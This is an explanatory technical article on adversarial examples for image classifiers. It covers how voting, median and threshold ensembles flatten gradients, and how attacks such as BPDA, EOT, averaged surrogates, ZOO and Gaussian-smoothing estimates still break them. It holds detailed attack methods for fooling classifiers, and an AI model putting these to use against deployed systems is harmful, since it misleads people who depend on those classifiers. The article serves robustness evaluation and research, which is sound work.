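# Ensembles that hide their gradient: voting, median and threshold rules, and the query attacks that need no gradient

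## Adversarial examples, ensembles and misleading gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. For example, changing every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice, in the right pattern, can make an image classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. Two research groups described the effect in 2013. Researchers have proposed defenses ever since, and many have failed. One kind of defense combines several models into an ensemble and determines the output by a vote or some other rule. Such ensembles can score well in robustness tests, but most of these tests search for adversarial examples by following the model's gradient, the slope of its error with respect to the input. A voting rule can flatten or scramble that slope without moving the adversarial examples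 any further from the original input.

### Perturbation budget and robust accuracy

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance but that the model labels incorrectly. The limit on that distance is the perturbation budget, ε. Work on images usually measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Every pixel value in the image can move up or down by that much at the same time.

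Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack. A defender wants a stricter measure, the share that no permitted change can make the model misclassify. Let r(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. The true figure at budget ε is the share of test inputs with r(x) > ε. An attack cannot measure r(x) directly. It searches for a misclassified input, and any it finds lies at a distance d(x) that is at least r(x). Counting the inputs with d(x) > ε therefore gives a number at least as high as the true one. If an attack breaks 40 images in 100, the true figure is at most 60%, and the next attack may lower that bound to 5%. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a strong defense and a weak attack produce the same high number, and that standard evaluations cannot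 distinguish them.

Shortening an attack to save computing time also raises the measured robustness. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut a standard attack from 100 steps to 40 and dropped one of its components, and it reports that some borderline samples escape as a result.

### What a gradient attack needs

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the ℓ∞ case, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set it out, the attack starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

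xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₖ, y) ) )

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label y. Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so each pixel value moves by the full step size α. Proj then clips the result to within ε of the original image. A single step of size ε is an older attack called the fast gradient sign method.

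To compute the gradient, PGD thus needs the model's weights and a differentiable path from the pixels to the loss. A step of finite size along that gradient must also change the loss in the direction the attacker wants.

A gradient can become useless to an attacker for trivial reasons. Classifiers usually turn their raw scores into probabilities, and the gradient of the common cross-entropy loss shrinks toward zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1. On a computer, it rounds to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model for which this happened at almost every pixel. The model classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and their improved PGD attack with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant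 made the attack far more effective, although it changes no decision because the largest score stays the largest. A fuller set of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.22%.

### What the attacker may see

Attackers differ in what they can observe, and each level of access suits a different attack.

| The attacker has | The attack it permits |
|---|---|
| The weights (white-box access) | PGD and other gradient attacks on the model itself |
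| Numerical scores for inputs of the attacker's choice | Score-based attacks, which compare scores at nearby inputs |
| Only the final label for such inputs | Decision-based attacks, which trace where the label changes |
| Only a similar model, or the means to train one | A gradient attack on the stand-in, with the results tried on the target |

Query attacks use only a model's outputs, whether scores or labels, on inputs the attacker chooses. "Black-box" is a looser term that can cover any access short of the weights, though *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) reserves it for attackers who work from a stand-in network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner object that the term has too many meanings and prefer to list what the attacker knows. They think a convincing defense should withstand an attacker who knows at least the architecture and training algorithm and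 is allowed to query the model.

The gradient of a similar model can be enough to attack a model whose own gradient is hidden. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues trained handwritten-digit classifiers on prediction services run by Amazon and Google, then treated them as black boxes. They sent 800 queries, fitted a simple substitute model using only the returned labels, and ran the one-step gradient attack on it. Of the resulting images, 96.19% fooled the Amazon model and 88.94% fooled the Google one, though the attack had a generous budget of 0.3 per pixel value. The companion study *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could substitute for every type of model it examined except decision trees, whose outputs jump in steps.

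### Why people combine models

An ensemble runs several models, its members, on the same input. If their outputs are f₁(x), …, fₙ(x), the ensemble outputs A(f₁(x), …, fₙ(x)), where A is the aggregation rule. A may average the members' scores, take the majority label or the median score, or answer only when the number of agreeing members passes a threshold.

The case for using an ensemble as a defense depends on its members failing differently. If a change fools one network but not the others, the others outvote that network, so an attacker has to find a single change that fools most of them at once. But a change computed on one model often fools another that was trained separately, even one of a different type. Athalye and colleagues, citing a 2017 study by He and co-authors, note that combined defenses are usually not much stronger than their strongest part.

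An average of smooth scores is smooth, but a vote count stays constant until a member changes its label, so a gradient attack gets no direction from it. A voting ensemble can therefore look more robust than its members under PGD even if its decision boundary is no further from the input.

### Masked gradients

Papernot and colleagues named this effect gradient masking, using the term for defenses that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each input the label of the closest training example. Such a model has no gradient to follow, but it is still sensitive to changes in some directions, so adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version of it often still work.

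Their experiments on handwritten digits show the difference between hiding the gradient and removing adversarial examples. They trained one network on adversarial examples of size 0.15 (adversarial training) and attacked it at size 0.3. A one-step attack computed on the network itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples computed on a stand-in model succeeded 38.54% of the time. For a second network, trained and attacked at 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. The first network had therefore lost its useful gradient but still had adversarial examples close by, whereas the second resisted both attacks. Both attacks used a single gradient step, so the second result does not prove robustness to stronger attacks. Defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the gradient near the training data, behaved like the first network, stopping the direct attack but having no effect on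 examples from an ordinary stand-in.

### Obfuscated gradients and their remedies

Two years later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against attackers with full access, and none offered a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce their accuracy below what the original papers claimed. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term *obfuscated gradients* for gradient masking caused by a defense's design, and they distinguished three causes.

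Shattered gradients come from operations that have no derivative, or from numerical errors that make the computed gradient wrong. A defense called thermometer encoding replaced each pixel value with a row of bits, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale became 1111110000. Most small changes to the pixel leave the bits unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around this by running the input forward through the real model, then substituting a smooth approximation for the problematic step when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, a ramp replaces each jump. In its original evaluation, the defense had 50% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 0%. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had a claimed robust accuracy of 80%, which fell to 30%, below the 47% measured for an adversarially trained network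 without the encoding.

BPDA runs the real model on the forward pass and uses a smooth approximation only on the backward pass, so the attacker always knows how the real model currently classifies the image. An attack on a smooth stand-in uses the approximation for both passes. Athalye and colleagues tried this and found it useless against one defense and many times less effective than BPDA against another. An attacker facing a voting ensemble has the same choice between smoothing the vote only to compute the gradient and smoothing it for the whole attack.

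Stochastic gradients arise when the model or the treatment of its input is random, so the gradient varies from run to run. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, switches off network units at random on every run. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) overcomes this by computing the gradient several times and averaging, which works because the gradient of an expected output equals the expected gradient. Averaging ten draws per attack step was enough to reduce the pruning defense's accuracy to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

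Exploding or vanishing gradients occur in defenses that feed an image through a long chain of computations before classifying it, because the gradient passes through so many stages that it becomes extremely large or shrinks to almost zero. PixelDefend, which first "purified" the image with a generative model, claimed 46% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced this to 9% by approximating the purification step in the backward pass.

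### Warning signs, and a defense that showed none

Athalye and colleagues also listed behaviour that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails to fool the model every time.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
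- A larger budget brings no more success.

None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working. In the thermometer paper, examples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 80%. The third sign appears in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of image classifiers for paper ballots. One iterative attack left a network at 16% accuracy even with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the entire image.

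Comparing black-box with white-box attacks is the most informative test for ensembles. Croce and Hein give an example, though from a single network. A defense called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer and zeroes the rest, which makes the output jump as the input changes. Its clean accuracy was 79.28%. One gradient-based attack found no adversarial examples, while the best gradient-based attack reduced accuracy to 32.34%. A random search that used only the model's output scores reduced it to 20.44%. Bender and colleagues suggest that if white-box attacks fail while black-box attacks do moderately well, the defense may combine some gradient masking with some real improvement.

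It became common for researchers to check for the five signs, find none, and conclude that masking played no part. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample. Parametric noise injection, which adds learned amounts of random noise inside a network, had shown none of the signs in its evaluation. On ImageNet photographs from 100 classes, at a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network kept 50.94% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, and 60.60% with noise added. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than the 50.94% without noise.

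The same reversal occurred in all sixteen versions they tested, across two architectures and two budgets. A one-step attack with the same averaging would have missed it in seven of them. Ten steps is a light attack by current standards, but a heavier one could only have lowered the noisy networks' scores further, and one counterexample is enough for the argument. The signs can indicate misleading gradients, but their absence doesn't rule them out. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the list, and admit that this would not catch every case either. It would not detect misleading gradients in a vote among fixed networks, because there is no randomness to average over.

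### AutoAttack and current practice

Much of the field now leans on AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein assembled so that nobody would have to tune an attack for each new defense. It has four components:

- APGD-CE is PGD with the cross-entropy loss and a step size that adjusts itself.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a loss that divides the gap between the leading scores by another gap between scores, so that multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect.
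- FAB also uses gradients, but looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack uses no gradient. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that improve the score.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. For 48 of 49 non-random models from published defenses, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense and said it was not the ultimate attack.

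AutoAttack remains the usual test of robustness in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) pairs it with the guidelines of Carlini and co-authors in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which recommend using varied attacks, adapting attacks to the defense, and checking that each has converged. RobustBench also allows for stronger attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure.

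The suite is poorly suited to testing an ensemble that hides its gradient. Three of the suite's four attacks follow gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs scores that respond to small changes, which a bare majority label does not provide. This fits the findings of Tramèr and colleagues, who circumvented thirteen published defenses, including ensembles, and concluded that adapting an attack to a defense cannot be automated. Nearly all of those defenses had already been tested with attacks meant to be adaptive. In some cases the researchers had more success with a score-based or decision-based attack than with a gradient attack, even though they had the model's weights.

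Scionis and colleagues object instead to testing at a single perturbation budget, ε, because the ranking of defenses changes with it. On CIFAR-10, under a distance that measures the overall size of the change, 17 defenses moved by at least five places when they varied ε. They propose plotting robust accuracy against ε and picking the best attacks from a large pool. At the ordinary ℓ∞ distance, their selection matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defenses. But attacks of the type they pool also mostly follow gradients, so a bigger pool helps little if masking defeats them all in the same way.

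Defense papers have begun to report tests for gradient masking. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed gradient with slopes measured by nudging the input, finds close agreement and gradients of ordinary size, and takes this as evidence against masking. The check rules out a broken or zero gradient, but it does not show that the local slope leads to an adversarial example several steps away. Comparing whole attacks is more informative, and *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for defenses that compress an image before classifying it. One compressor withstood attacks that used gradients computed through it but collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. Another lost only a little accuracy to black-box attacks and BPDA. Attacks with its true gradient were the most effective or close to it, except at a large budget of 16/255, where BPDA sometimes did better.

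## What votes, medians and thresholds do to the gradient: a three-member example

For an ensemble of three linear members, school geometry gives r(x), the distance from an input to the nearest mistake, exactly. Let each input consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and let there be two classes. The members compute these scores:

s₁ = 1 − x₁

s₂ = 3 − x₂

s₃ = 2 − x₁ − x₂/2

A member votes for the true class if its score is positive and for the other class if it is negative. At the input (0, 0) the scores are 1, 3 and 2, so all three members are right. Distances here are straight-line distances, not the largest change to a single value. The distance from the input to a linear member's boundary, the line where its score is zero, is the score divided by the length of the gradient. This distance is 1 for member 1, 3 for member 2 and 2/√1.25 ≈ 1.789 for member 3.

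The aggregation rules long predate the study of adversarial examples. *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) defines them for members that output a probability for each class. The sum rule picks the class with the highest average probability, and the median rule picks the class with the highest median. A majority vote first "hardens" each member's output, setting its top class to 1 and every other class to 0, then adds the results. The rules were meant to improve accuracy on ordinary data, and the sum rule did best in the paper's experiments. Hardening is the step that matters to an attacker, because it removes the slope from each member's output before the outputs are combined.

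### The hard vote

Near (0, 0) the vote is three to zero, and no small change to the input alters it, so its gradient there is zero. The gradient is also zero at every other point that isn't exactly on a member's boundary. On a boundary the vote jumps, so it has no gradient.

Against this vote, PGD therefore never leaves its random starting point. If the budget is 2, that point lies in the disc of radius 2 around the input. The vote is wrong in about 2% of the disc, so only about one random start in fifty is an adversarial example. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values instead of two coordinates, a random start would almost never be adversarial if the boundary were at the same relative distance, and an evaluator would record the input as robust.

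It is not robust at that budget. The vote flips as soon as two members are wrong at the same time, and there are three pairs to try:

| Members that must both be wrong | Nearest point | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.789 |
| 2 and 3 | (0.5, 3) | 3.041 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 3) | 3.162 |

So r(x) is 1.789. At (1.6, 0.8) the scores are −0.6, 2.2 and 0. Member 1 is already wrong and member 2 is still right, so the outcome depends on member 3, the pivotal member, whose score is just reaching zero. Member 1's boundary is closer to the input, at (1, 0), but crossing it there only changes the vote from 3–0 to 2–1.

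### Why the boundary still has a direction

The majority vote changes only where some member changes its label, so with any members, every point on the majority boundary lies on at least one member's boundary. If a point lies on only one member's boundary, the other members must be evenly split, because otherwise one changed label could not change the result.

In the example the majority boundary consists of four pieces:

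| Piece of the majority boundary | Pivotal member | The other two |
|---|---|---|
| The line x₁ + x₂/2 = 2, where x₁ is above 1 | 3 | 1 wrong, 2 right |
| The segment from (1, 2) to (1, 3) | 1 | 3 wrong, 2 right |
| The segment from (1, 3) to (0.5, 3) | 2 | 3 wrong, 1 right |
| The line x₁ + x₂/2 = 2, where x₁ is below 0.5 | 3 | 2 wrong, 1 right |

Each piece of the boundary is as smooth as the member it comes from, and only the corners have no definite perpendicular direction. At (1.6, 0.8), that direction is the direction of member 3's gradient, (1, 0.5). An attacker with the weights can get this direction by computing the pivotal member's gradient. An attacker who sees only the final label can estimate it by testing which side of the boundary nearby points fall on. The vote has no useful gradient at the input, but its boundary has a definite perpendicular direction nearly everywhere, as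 an ordinary network's boundary does.

### The median

Now let the ensemble output the median of the three scores and decide by its sign. At (0, 0) the median is 2, which is member 3's score, so the median's gradient is member 3's gradient, (−1, −1/2). Moving against this gradient leads in a straight line to (1.6, 0.8), the nearest point where the decision flips, and member 3's score is the median along the whole path.

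*Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) explains that sorting a list of numbers is piecewise linear, with kinks where two entries swap places, while ranking them is piecewise constant, so its derivatives are zero or undefined. A median is one entry of the sorted list, and a vote count is a rank, since the number of positive scores gives the position of zero among the scores.

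The kinks matter when the attack crosses one. At x₁ = 1, members 1 and 3 have equal scores where x₂ = 2. As x₂ increases past 2, the median switches from s₃ to s₁, and its gradient jumps from (−1, −1/2) to (−1, 0). The median's value is continuous there, but its direction of steepest descent changes abruptly, so an attack with large steps can overshoot.

With two classes and an odd number of members, the median and the vote always make the same decision. Among 2k + 1 scores, the median has k on either side. If it is positive, at least k + 1 scores are positive and the true class has a majority. By the same argument, a negative median means a majority for the other class. The two ensembles therefore have the same boundary and the same r(x) for every input, yet PGD makes no progress against the vote and moves directly to the nearest misclassified point against the median. Any difference between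 their measured robust accuracies comes only from the attack.

The majority vote and the sign of the median always agree only when the number of members is odd. With four scores of 3, 0.5, −1 and −2, the vote is tied, but the median, which is the average of the middle two, is −0.25.

### The threshold

A cautious ensemble might answer only when all three members agree and refuse otherwise. The attacker must then fool all three to get a wrong answer. The nearest point where that happens is (1, 3), at distance 3.162, where members 1 and 2 both reach zero and member 3 is already wrong. Fooling only the most fragile member, at (1, 0) and distance 1.0, is enough to cause a refusal.

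Compared with the majority vote, the rule means an attacker must change the input 77% more to get a wrong answer, but 44% less to stop the ensemble from answering. The boundary really moves in both cases. Whether this makes the ensemble more robust depends on how much harm a refusal does. A spam filter that passes doubtful messages to a person can safely refuse to classify some of them, but a car's pedestrian detector probably can't safely refuse. Tramèr and colleagues set a version of this question as an exercise, asking readers whether a defense would be more robust if it answered only when all its parts agreed.

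The same trade-off holds for larger ensembles. If all n members are initially correct and the ensemble requires m of them to agree, an attacker must fool m members to get a wrong answer and n − m + 1 to get a refusal. With nine members and a threshold of seven, the attacker must fool seven for a wrong answer but only three for a refusal.

The threshold rule also has a zero gradient almost everywhere, because it too depends only on hardened votes. An evaluator who ran PGD on it would find it robust and could attribute all of that apparent robustness to the agreement requirement. The requirement does add some robustness by making wrong answers further from the input, but PGD would fail on the flat gradient even if it didn't.

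### Attacking a smooth stand-in

An attacker with the weights can avoid the flat gradient by attacking a surrogate, which is a smooth function of the same members, and then trying the results on the real ensemble. *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most common approach is to average the members' gradients.

The mean score is 2 − (2/3)x₁ − x₂/2. An attacker who uses it as a surrogate and follows its gradient downhill from (0, 0) moves in the direction (0.8, 0.6). Member 1 changes its vote after a distance of 1.25. Member 3 changes its vote after 1.818, at about (1.45, 1.09), which flips the majority. This distance is less than 2% longer than the shortest possible.

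*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) lists three averages in use: those of the members' probabilities, raw scores and losses. The choice barely matters in this example. If the usual logistic function turns the three scores into probabilities, following the gradient of the mean probability in a straight line from (0, 0) flips the vote at 1.809, and following that of the mean cross-entropy loss flips it at 1.823. When the limit applies to the largest change in any one coordinate, as in most work on images, the sign step moves both coordinates equally and flips the vote at 4/3, the smallest change that can flip it.

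The attacker must judge success on the real ensemble. The vote flips at 1.818, where the mean score is still 0.485, and the averaged model stays right until 2.4. With a budget of 2, an attacker who checked only the averaged model would report failure despite having found a working adversarial example.

The mismatch also affects the search. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They point out that averaging the members of a majority vote violates this, because fooling two members is enough to change the vote, however confident the third is. At (0.9, 1.9) the mean score is 0.45 and all three members are right. Just beyond (1.6, 0.8) the mean is higher, about 0.53, but the vote is wrong. An attack that only lowers the mean would rank the first point as better. Attacks that use the mean as a surrogate have nevertheless broken published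 voting defenses.

BPDA keeps the vote and uses the average only for the gradient. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, consider BPDA inapplicable to votes because they take it to require the identity function as the substitute. But BPDA broke thermometer encoding with a ramp, which is not the identity function.

### When one member dominates

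Rescaling a member's scores changes no vote, but it can make the surrogate's gradient a poor attack direction. If s₂ is multiplied by ten, it becomes 30 − 10x₂. Member 2's boundary and the majority's boundary stay where they were, but the average gradient now points almost entirely along x₂, towards the member that is hardest to fool. Following it flips the vote only at a distance of 3.054, 71% further than necessary. With a budget of 2 or even 3, this attack fails and the ensemble appears robust.

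Ravikumar and colleagues found the same problem in ensembles of image classifiers and named it gradient domination. In one of their examples, the averaged gradient pointed in almost the same direction as a single member's gradient. They fix this by taking the sign of each member's gradient before averaging, so that every member has equal influence on each pixel. This multiplied the attack's success rate by up to 1.56. The gains were clearest at small perturbation budgets, and at about 0.03 per pixel value the other attacks did nearly as well. When the budget limits straight-line distance, the equivalent fix is to scale each member's gradient to length one. In our three-member example, this gives 1.821 whether or not s₂ is multiplied by ten.

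Devvrit and colleagues proposed a different remedy for majority votes, which uses the pivotal-member argument directly. At each step, the attacker picks the member with the lowest probability for the true class among those that are still right, and takes a small step against it. In the example, the attack first moves the input to member 1's boundary at (1, 0), then turns to member 3 and flips the vote at (1.8, 0.4), a distance of 1.844. This path is slightly longer than necessary, since an attack on member 3 alone would have fooled member 1 on the way, but the attack would still work if any member's gradient were rescaled.

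The surrogate also has to suit the rule. Against the unanimity threshold, following the mean score gives a wrong answer only at a distance of 5.0, because the direction (0.8, 0.6) is slow to reach member 2's boundary. Repeatedly lowering whichever score is highest does much better. With small steps, this method moves up to (0, 2), where all three scores equal 1, and then alternates between members 1 and 2 until it gets close to (1, 3), the best possible point.

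### Effects on the boundary

Hardened votes flatten the gradient, but a change of aggregation rule can also move the boundary. For the three original members:

| Rule | Gradient at (0, 0) | Distance to the nearest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Zero | 1.789 |
| Median score | (−1, −1/2) | 1.789 |
| Mean score | (−2/3, −1/2) | 2.4 |
| Unanimity, otherwise refusal | Zero | 3.162 (refusal at 1.0) |

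The two columns vary independently. The mean score has a usable gradient and is harder to fool at this input than the vote, whose gradient is useless. Multiplying s₁ by ten, so that the most fragile member also has the largest scores, reverses this ranking. The mean's boundary moves in from 2.4 to 1.351, while the vote's stays at 1.789. Relatedly, Kittler and colleagues recommend the median because a single outlying output can pull an average to the wrong class.

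Devvrit and colleagues saw this in practice when they added the raw scores of three adversarially trained networks. Attacks reduced the sum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 51.9%. On the same attacked images, two of the networks were still right about two thirds of the time, while the third had fallen to 48.8% and its scores had pulled the sum toward wrong answers. A majority vote would have classified some of those images correctly, and this benefit does not come from hiding the gradient.

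A vote can also be harder to fool than any of its members. Let member 1 respond to x₁ in the opposite direction, s₁ = 1 + x₁. Its score at the input is still 1 and its boundary is still at distance 1, but on the other side, so a change that fools member 3 no longer fools member 1 on the way. The nearest flip of the majority moves from distance 1.789 to 3.041, at (0.5, 3), which is slightly farther than the most robust member's boundary. The vote's gradient at the input is zero in both cases, so PGD on the vote would not reveal the improvement. The other attacks also become less effective. Following the mean score's gradient flips the vote only at distance 4.0. The median's gradient points towards member 3's boundary for a distance of 0.5, then switches to member 1's gradient and points partly back, so small steps zigzag instead of heading for the flip.

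If all members of an odd-sized ensemble are right, a change can't make the majority wrong until it is large enough to fool more than half of the members when each is attacked alone, so the vote's r(x) is at least the median of the members' distances. In the original example, r(x) equals this bound, 1.789. With member 1 reversed, the bound is the same but r(x) is 3.041. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) applies this kind of reasoning to members with certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget alters a member's label, and finds that voting keeps such proofs valid. In its experiments, though, a weighted vote usually had the same certified accuracy as its best member alone, and unweighted votes did poorly.

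### Several classes and deep networks

With three or more classes, the median rule and the vote can disagree. Suppose three members give these probabilities:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Member 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Two members vote for A, but B has the highest median. An attacker can no longer swap voting and the median for each other and be sure that the boundary stays the same.

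Fooling a majority is also no longer enough to control the vote. If two of three members are wrong but predict different classes, each class has one vote and the tie-breaking rule decides. The ensembles of Devvrit and colleagues and of Ravikumar and colleagues then output the answer of a randomly chosen member. A reliable attack has to push two members to the same wrong class, so the attacker may have to try each class in turn. The argument about the pieces of the boundary still holds if the tie-breaking rule is fixed, because the output still changes only where some member's label changes.

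The main difference between deep networks and the example is that deep networks' scores curve. The gradient at the input describes the score only nearby, so following even a correct gradient may not lead to the closest misclassified input. With curved scores, a hard vote's gradient is still flat and the pivotal member plays the same role. The averaged surrogate's small overshoot, however, depends on the scores being linear and on how closely the members' weak directions align.

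Devvrit and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained by five methods of adversarial training. They attacked the two networks in each pair separately and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Under PGD, the average cosine ranged from 0.24 to 0.51 for two networks trained by the same method and from 0.20 to 0.44 for different methods. Unrelated directions among 3,072 pixel values would average close to 0. In the three-member example, the cosine is 0.89 for the gradients of members 1 and 3, whose shared weakness makes the majority easy to flip, and 0.45 for those of members 2 and 3. The changes that fool the trained networks overlap less than the gradients of members 1 and 3 but far more than chance would produce, so a vote could push the boundary outwards and a single change could still fool several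 members at once.

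## Attacks that search using scores

A score-based attack needs no weights or derivatives, so a flat or broken gradient does not stop it directly. It fails when the output is flat over every input it tries, because equal scores don't show which way to move. Whether that happens depends mostly on how far apart those inputs are.

### One pixel value at a time

The plainest method measures a separate slope for each pixel value. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raised and lowered pixel value i by a small amount h and compared the results:

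ĝᵢ = ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a change to pixel value i alone, and h was 0.0001 in all their experiments. The function f is the logarithm of the true class's probability minus the logarithm of the highest other probability, so the model misclassifies the image once f falls below zero. They found the logarithms essential, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. The attack's name is short for zeroth order optimization, which means minimising a function using its values but not its derivatives.

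Estimating the gradient takes two queries per pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries and an attack of a hundred steps takes 614,400. Chen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network whose inputs measure 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, and one full gradient for that network would take 536,406 queries.

They therefore never computed the full gradient. For each update, they picked 128 pixel values at random, estimated their slopes with 256 queries and changed only those values. For large images, they began by searching over a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged to the size of the image, and moved to finer patterns when progress slowed. They also sampled more often from regions where earlier updates had made large changes. Chen and colleagues report that the attack was about as effective as the leading white-box attack of the time,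 though slower.

This method gets almost no information from an ensemble that returns only vote counts. Changing one pixel value by 0.0001, about a fortieth of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, will almost never change a member's label. Both queries therefore almost always return the same count, which makes the estimated slope zero.

### Finely quantised outputs

The failure comes from the step size h. Tramèr and colleagues imagine rounding an undefended network's final scores extremely finely. The gradient is then zero or undefined everywhere, so a naive gradient attack fails, but the network is as easy to fool as before and finite differences still work on it.

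Finite-difference estimates work as long as the scores of the two queries differ by many rounding steps. Suppose the score is 1 − x, rounded to the nearest 0.001, and the queries are at x − h and x + h. With h = 0.0001, the true scores differ by 0.0002, a fifth of one rounding step. Most of the time both round to the same number and the estimated slope is 0. Occasionally they round to different numbers and the estimate is −5. With h = 0.1, the true scores differ by 0.2 and rounding changes that difference by at most 0.001, so the estimate is within 0.5% of the true slope, −1.

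Tramèr and colleagues use the example to argue against the assumption that gradient attacks are always stronger than attacks that don't use the weights. They add that an attacker who has the weights could simply delete the rounding step. A vote count is much coarser than the rounding, with only four possible values for three members, and an attacker can't change it by slightly changing a single pixel value. The queries have to change many pixel values at once, and by larger amounts.

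### The slope of a smoothed step

Random noise does this. Let u be a list of independent Gaussian random numbers, one per pixel value, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Define a smoothed version of f as its average over noisy copies of the input:

F(x) = E[ f(x + σu) ]

The number σ sets the size of the noise and works as a search radius. F has a gradient everywhere even if f is a staircase. To see why, write the average as an integral over the noisy points z = x + σu:

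F(x) = ∫ f(z) · p(z − x) dz, where p(z − x) is proportional to exp( −|z − x|² / 2σ² )

The input x now appears only inside the Gaussian density p, which is smooth. Differentiating p with respect to x multiplies it by (z − x)/σ², which equals u/σ. Therefore

∇F(x) = E[ f(x + σu) · u ] / σ

The right-hand side contains values of f but no derivatives, so an attacker can estimate it by sampling several values of u, querying the model at each x + σu, and averaging the results. The identity holds for any bounded f, including a vote count.

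A step function in one dimension shows how much σ matters. Let f be 0 when x is below 1 and 1 otherwise, and let the attacker start at x = 0. A noisy query crosses the step only if σu is at least 1, and the slope of F at 0 is φ(1/σ)/σ, where φ is the standard Gaussian density.

| σ | Slope of F at distance 1 from the step | Share of queries that cross the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻²² | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
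| 0.25 | 0.0005 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.108 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.242 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.176 | 31% |

At σ = 0.5 the slope is about 0.108, which an attacker can detect, although there is still a 10% chance that none of 100 queries crosses the step. At σ = 0.1 the slope is effectively zero, because no feasible number of queries would produce a crossing. The slope is greatest when σ equals the distance to the step and falls beyond that, so the search radius has to match the width of the plateau.

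This is harder to arrange on images. Suppose a member's boundary is flat and every pixel value matters equally for crossing it. A sign step of 8/255 shifts each of the 3,072 values in the direction that helps, which brings the image 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 closer to the boundary in straight-line distance. Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 has about the same total length, but it typically moves the image only 0.03 along that direction because the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel. A boundary within reach of the sign step can therefore lie 55σ from the input, where the smoothed slope is practically zero. Raising σ enough to reach it would add so much noise that the picture would be lost.

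With vote counts, the attack gets a signal only where some member's boundary is within a few σ of the current image. A mean or median score doesn't have this problem, because even small noise changes it a little. Attacks that need only the final label avoid it by starting from an image the model already gets wrong.

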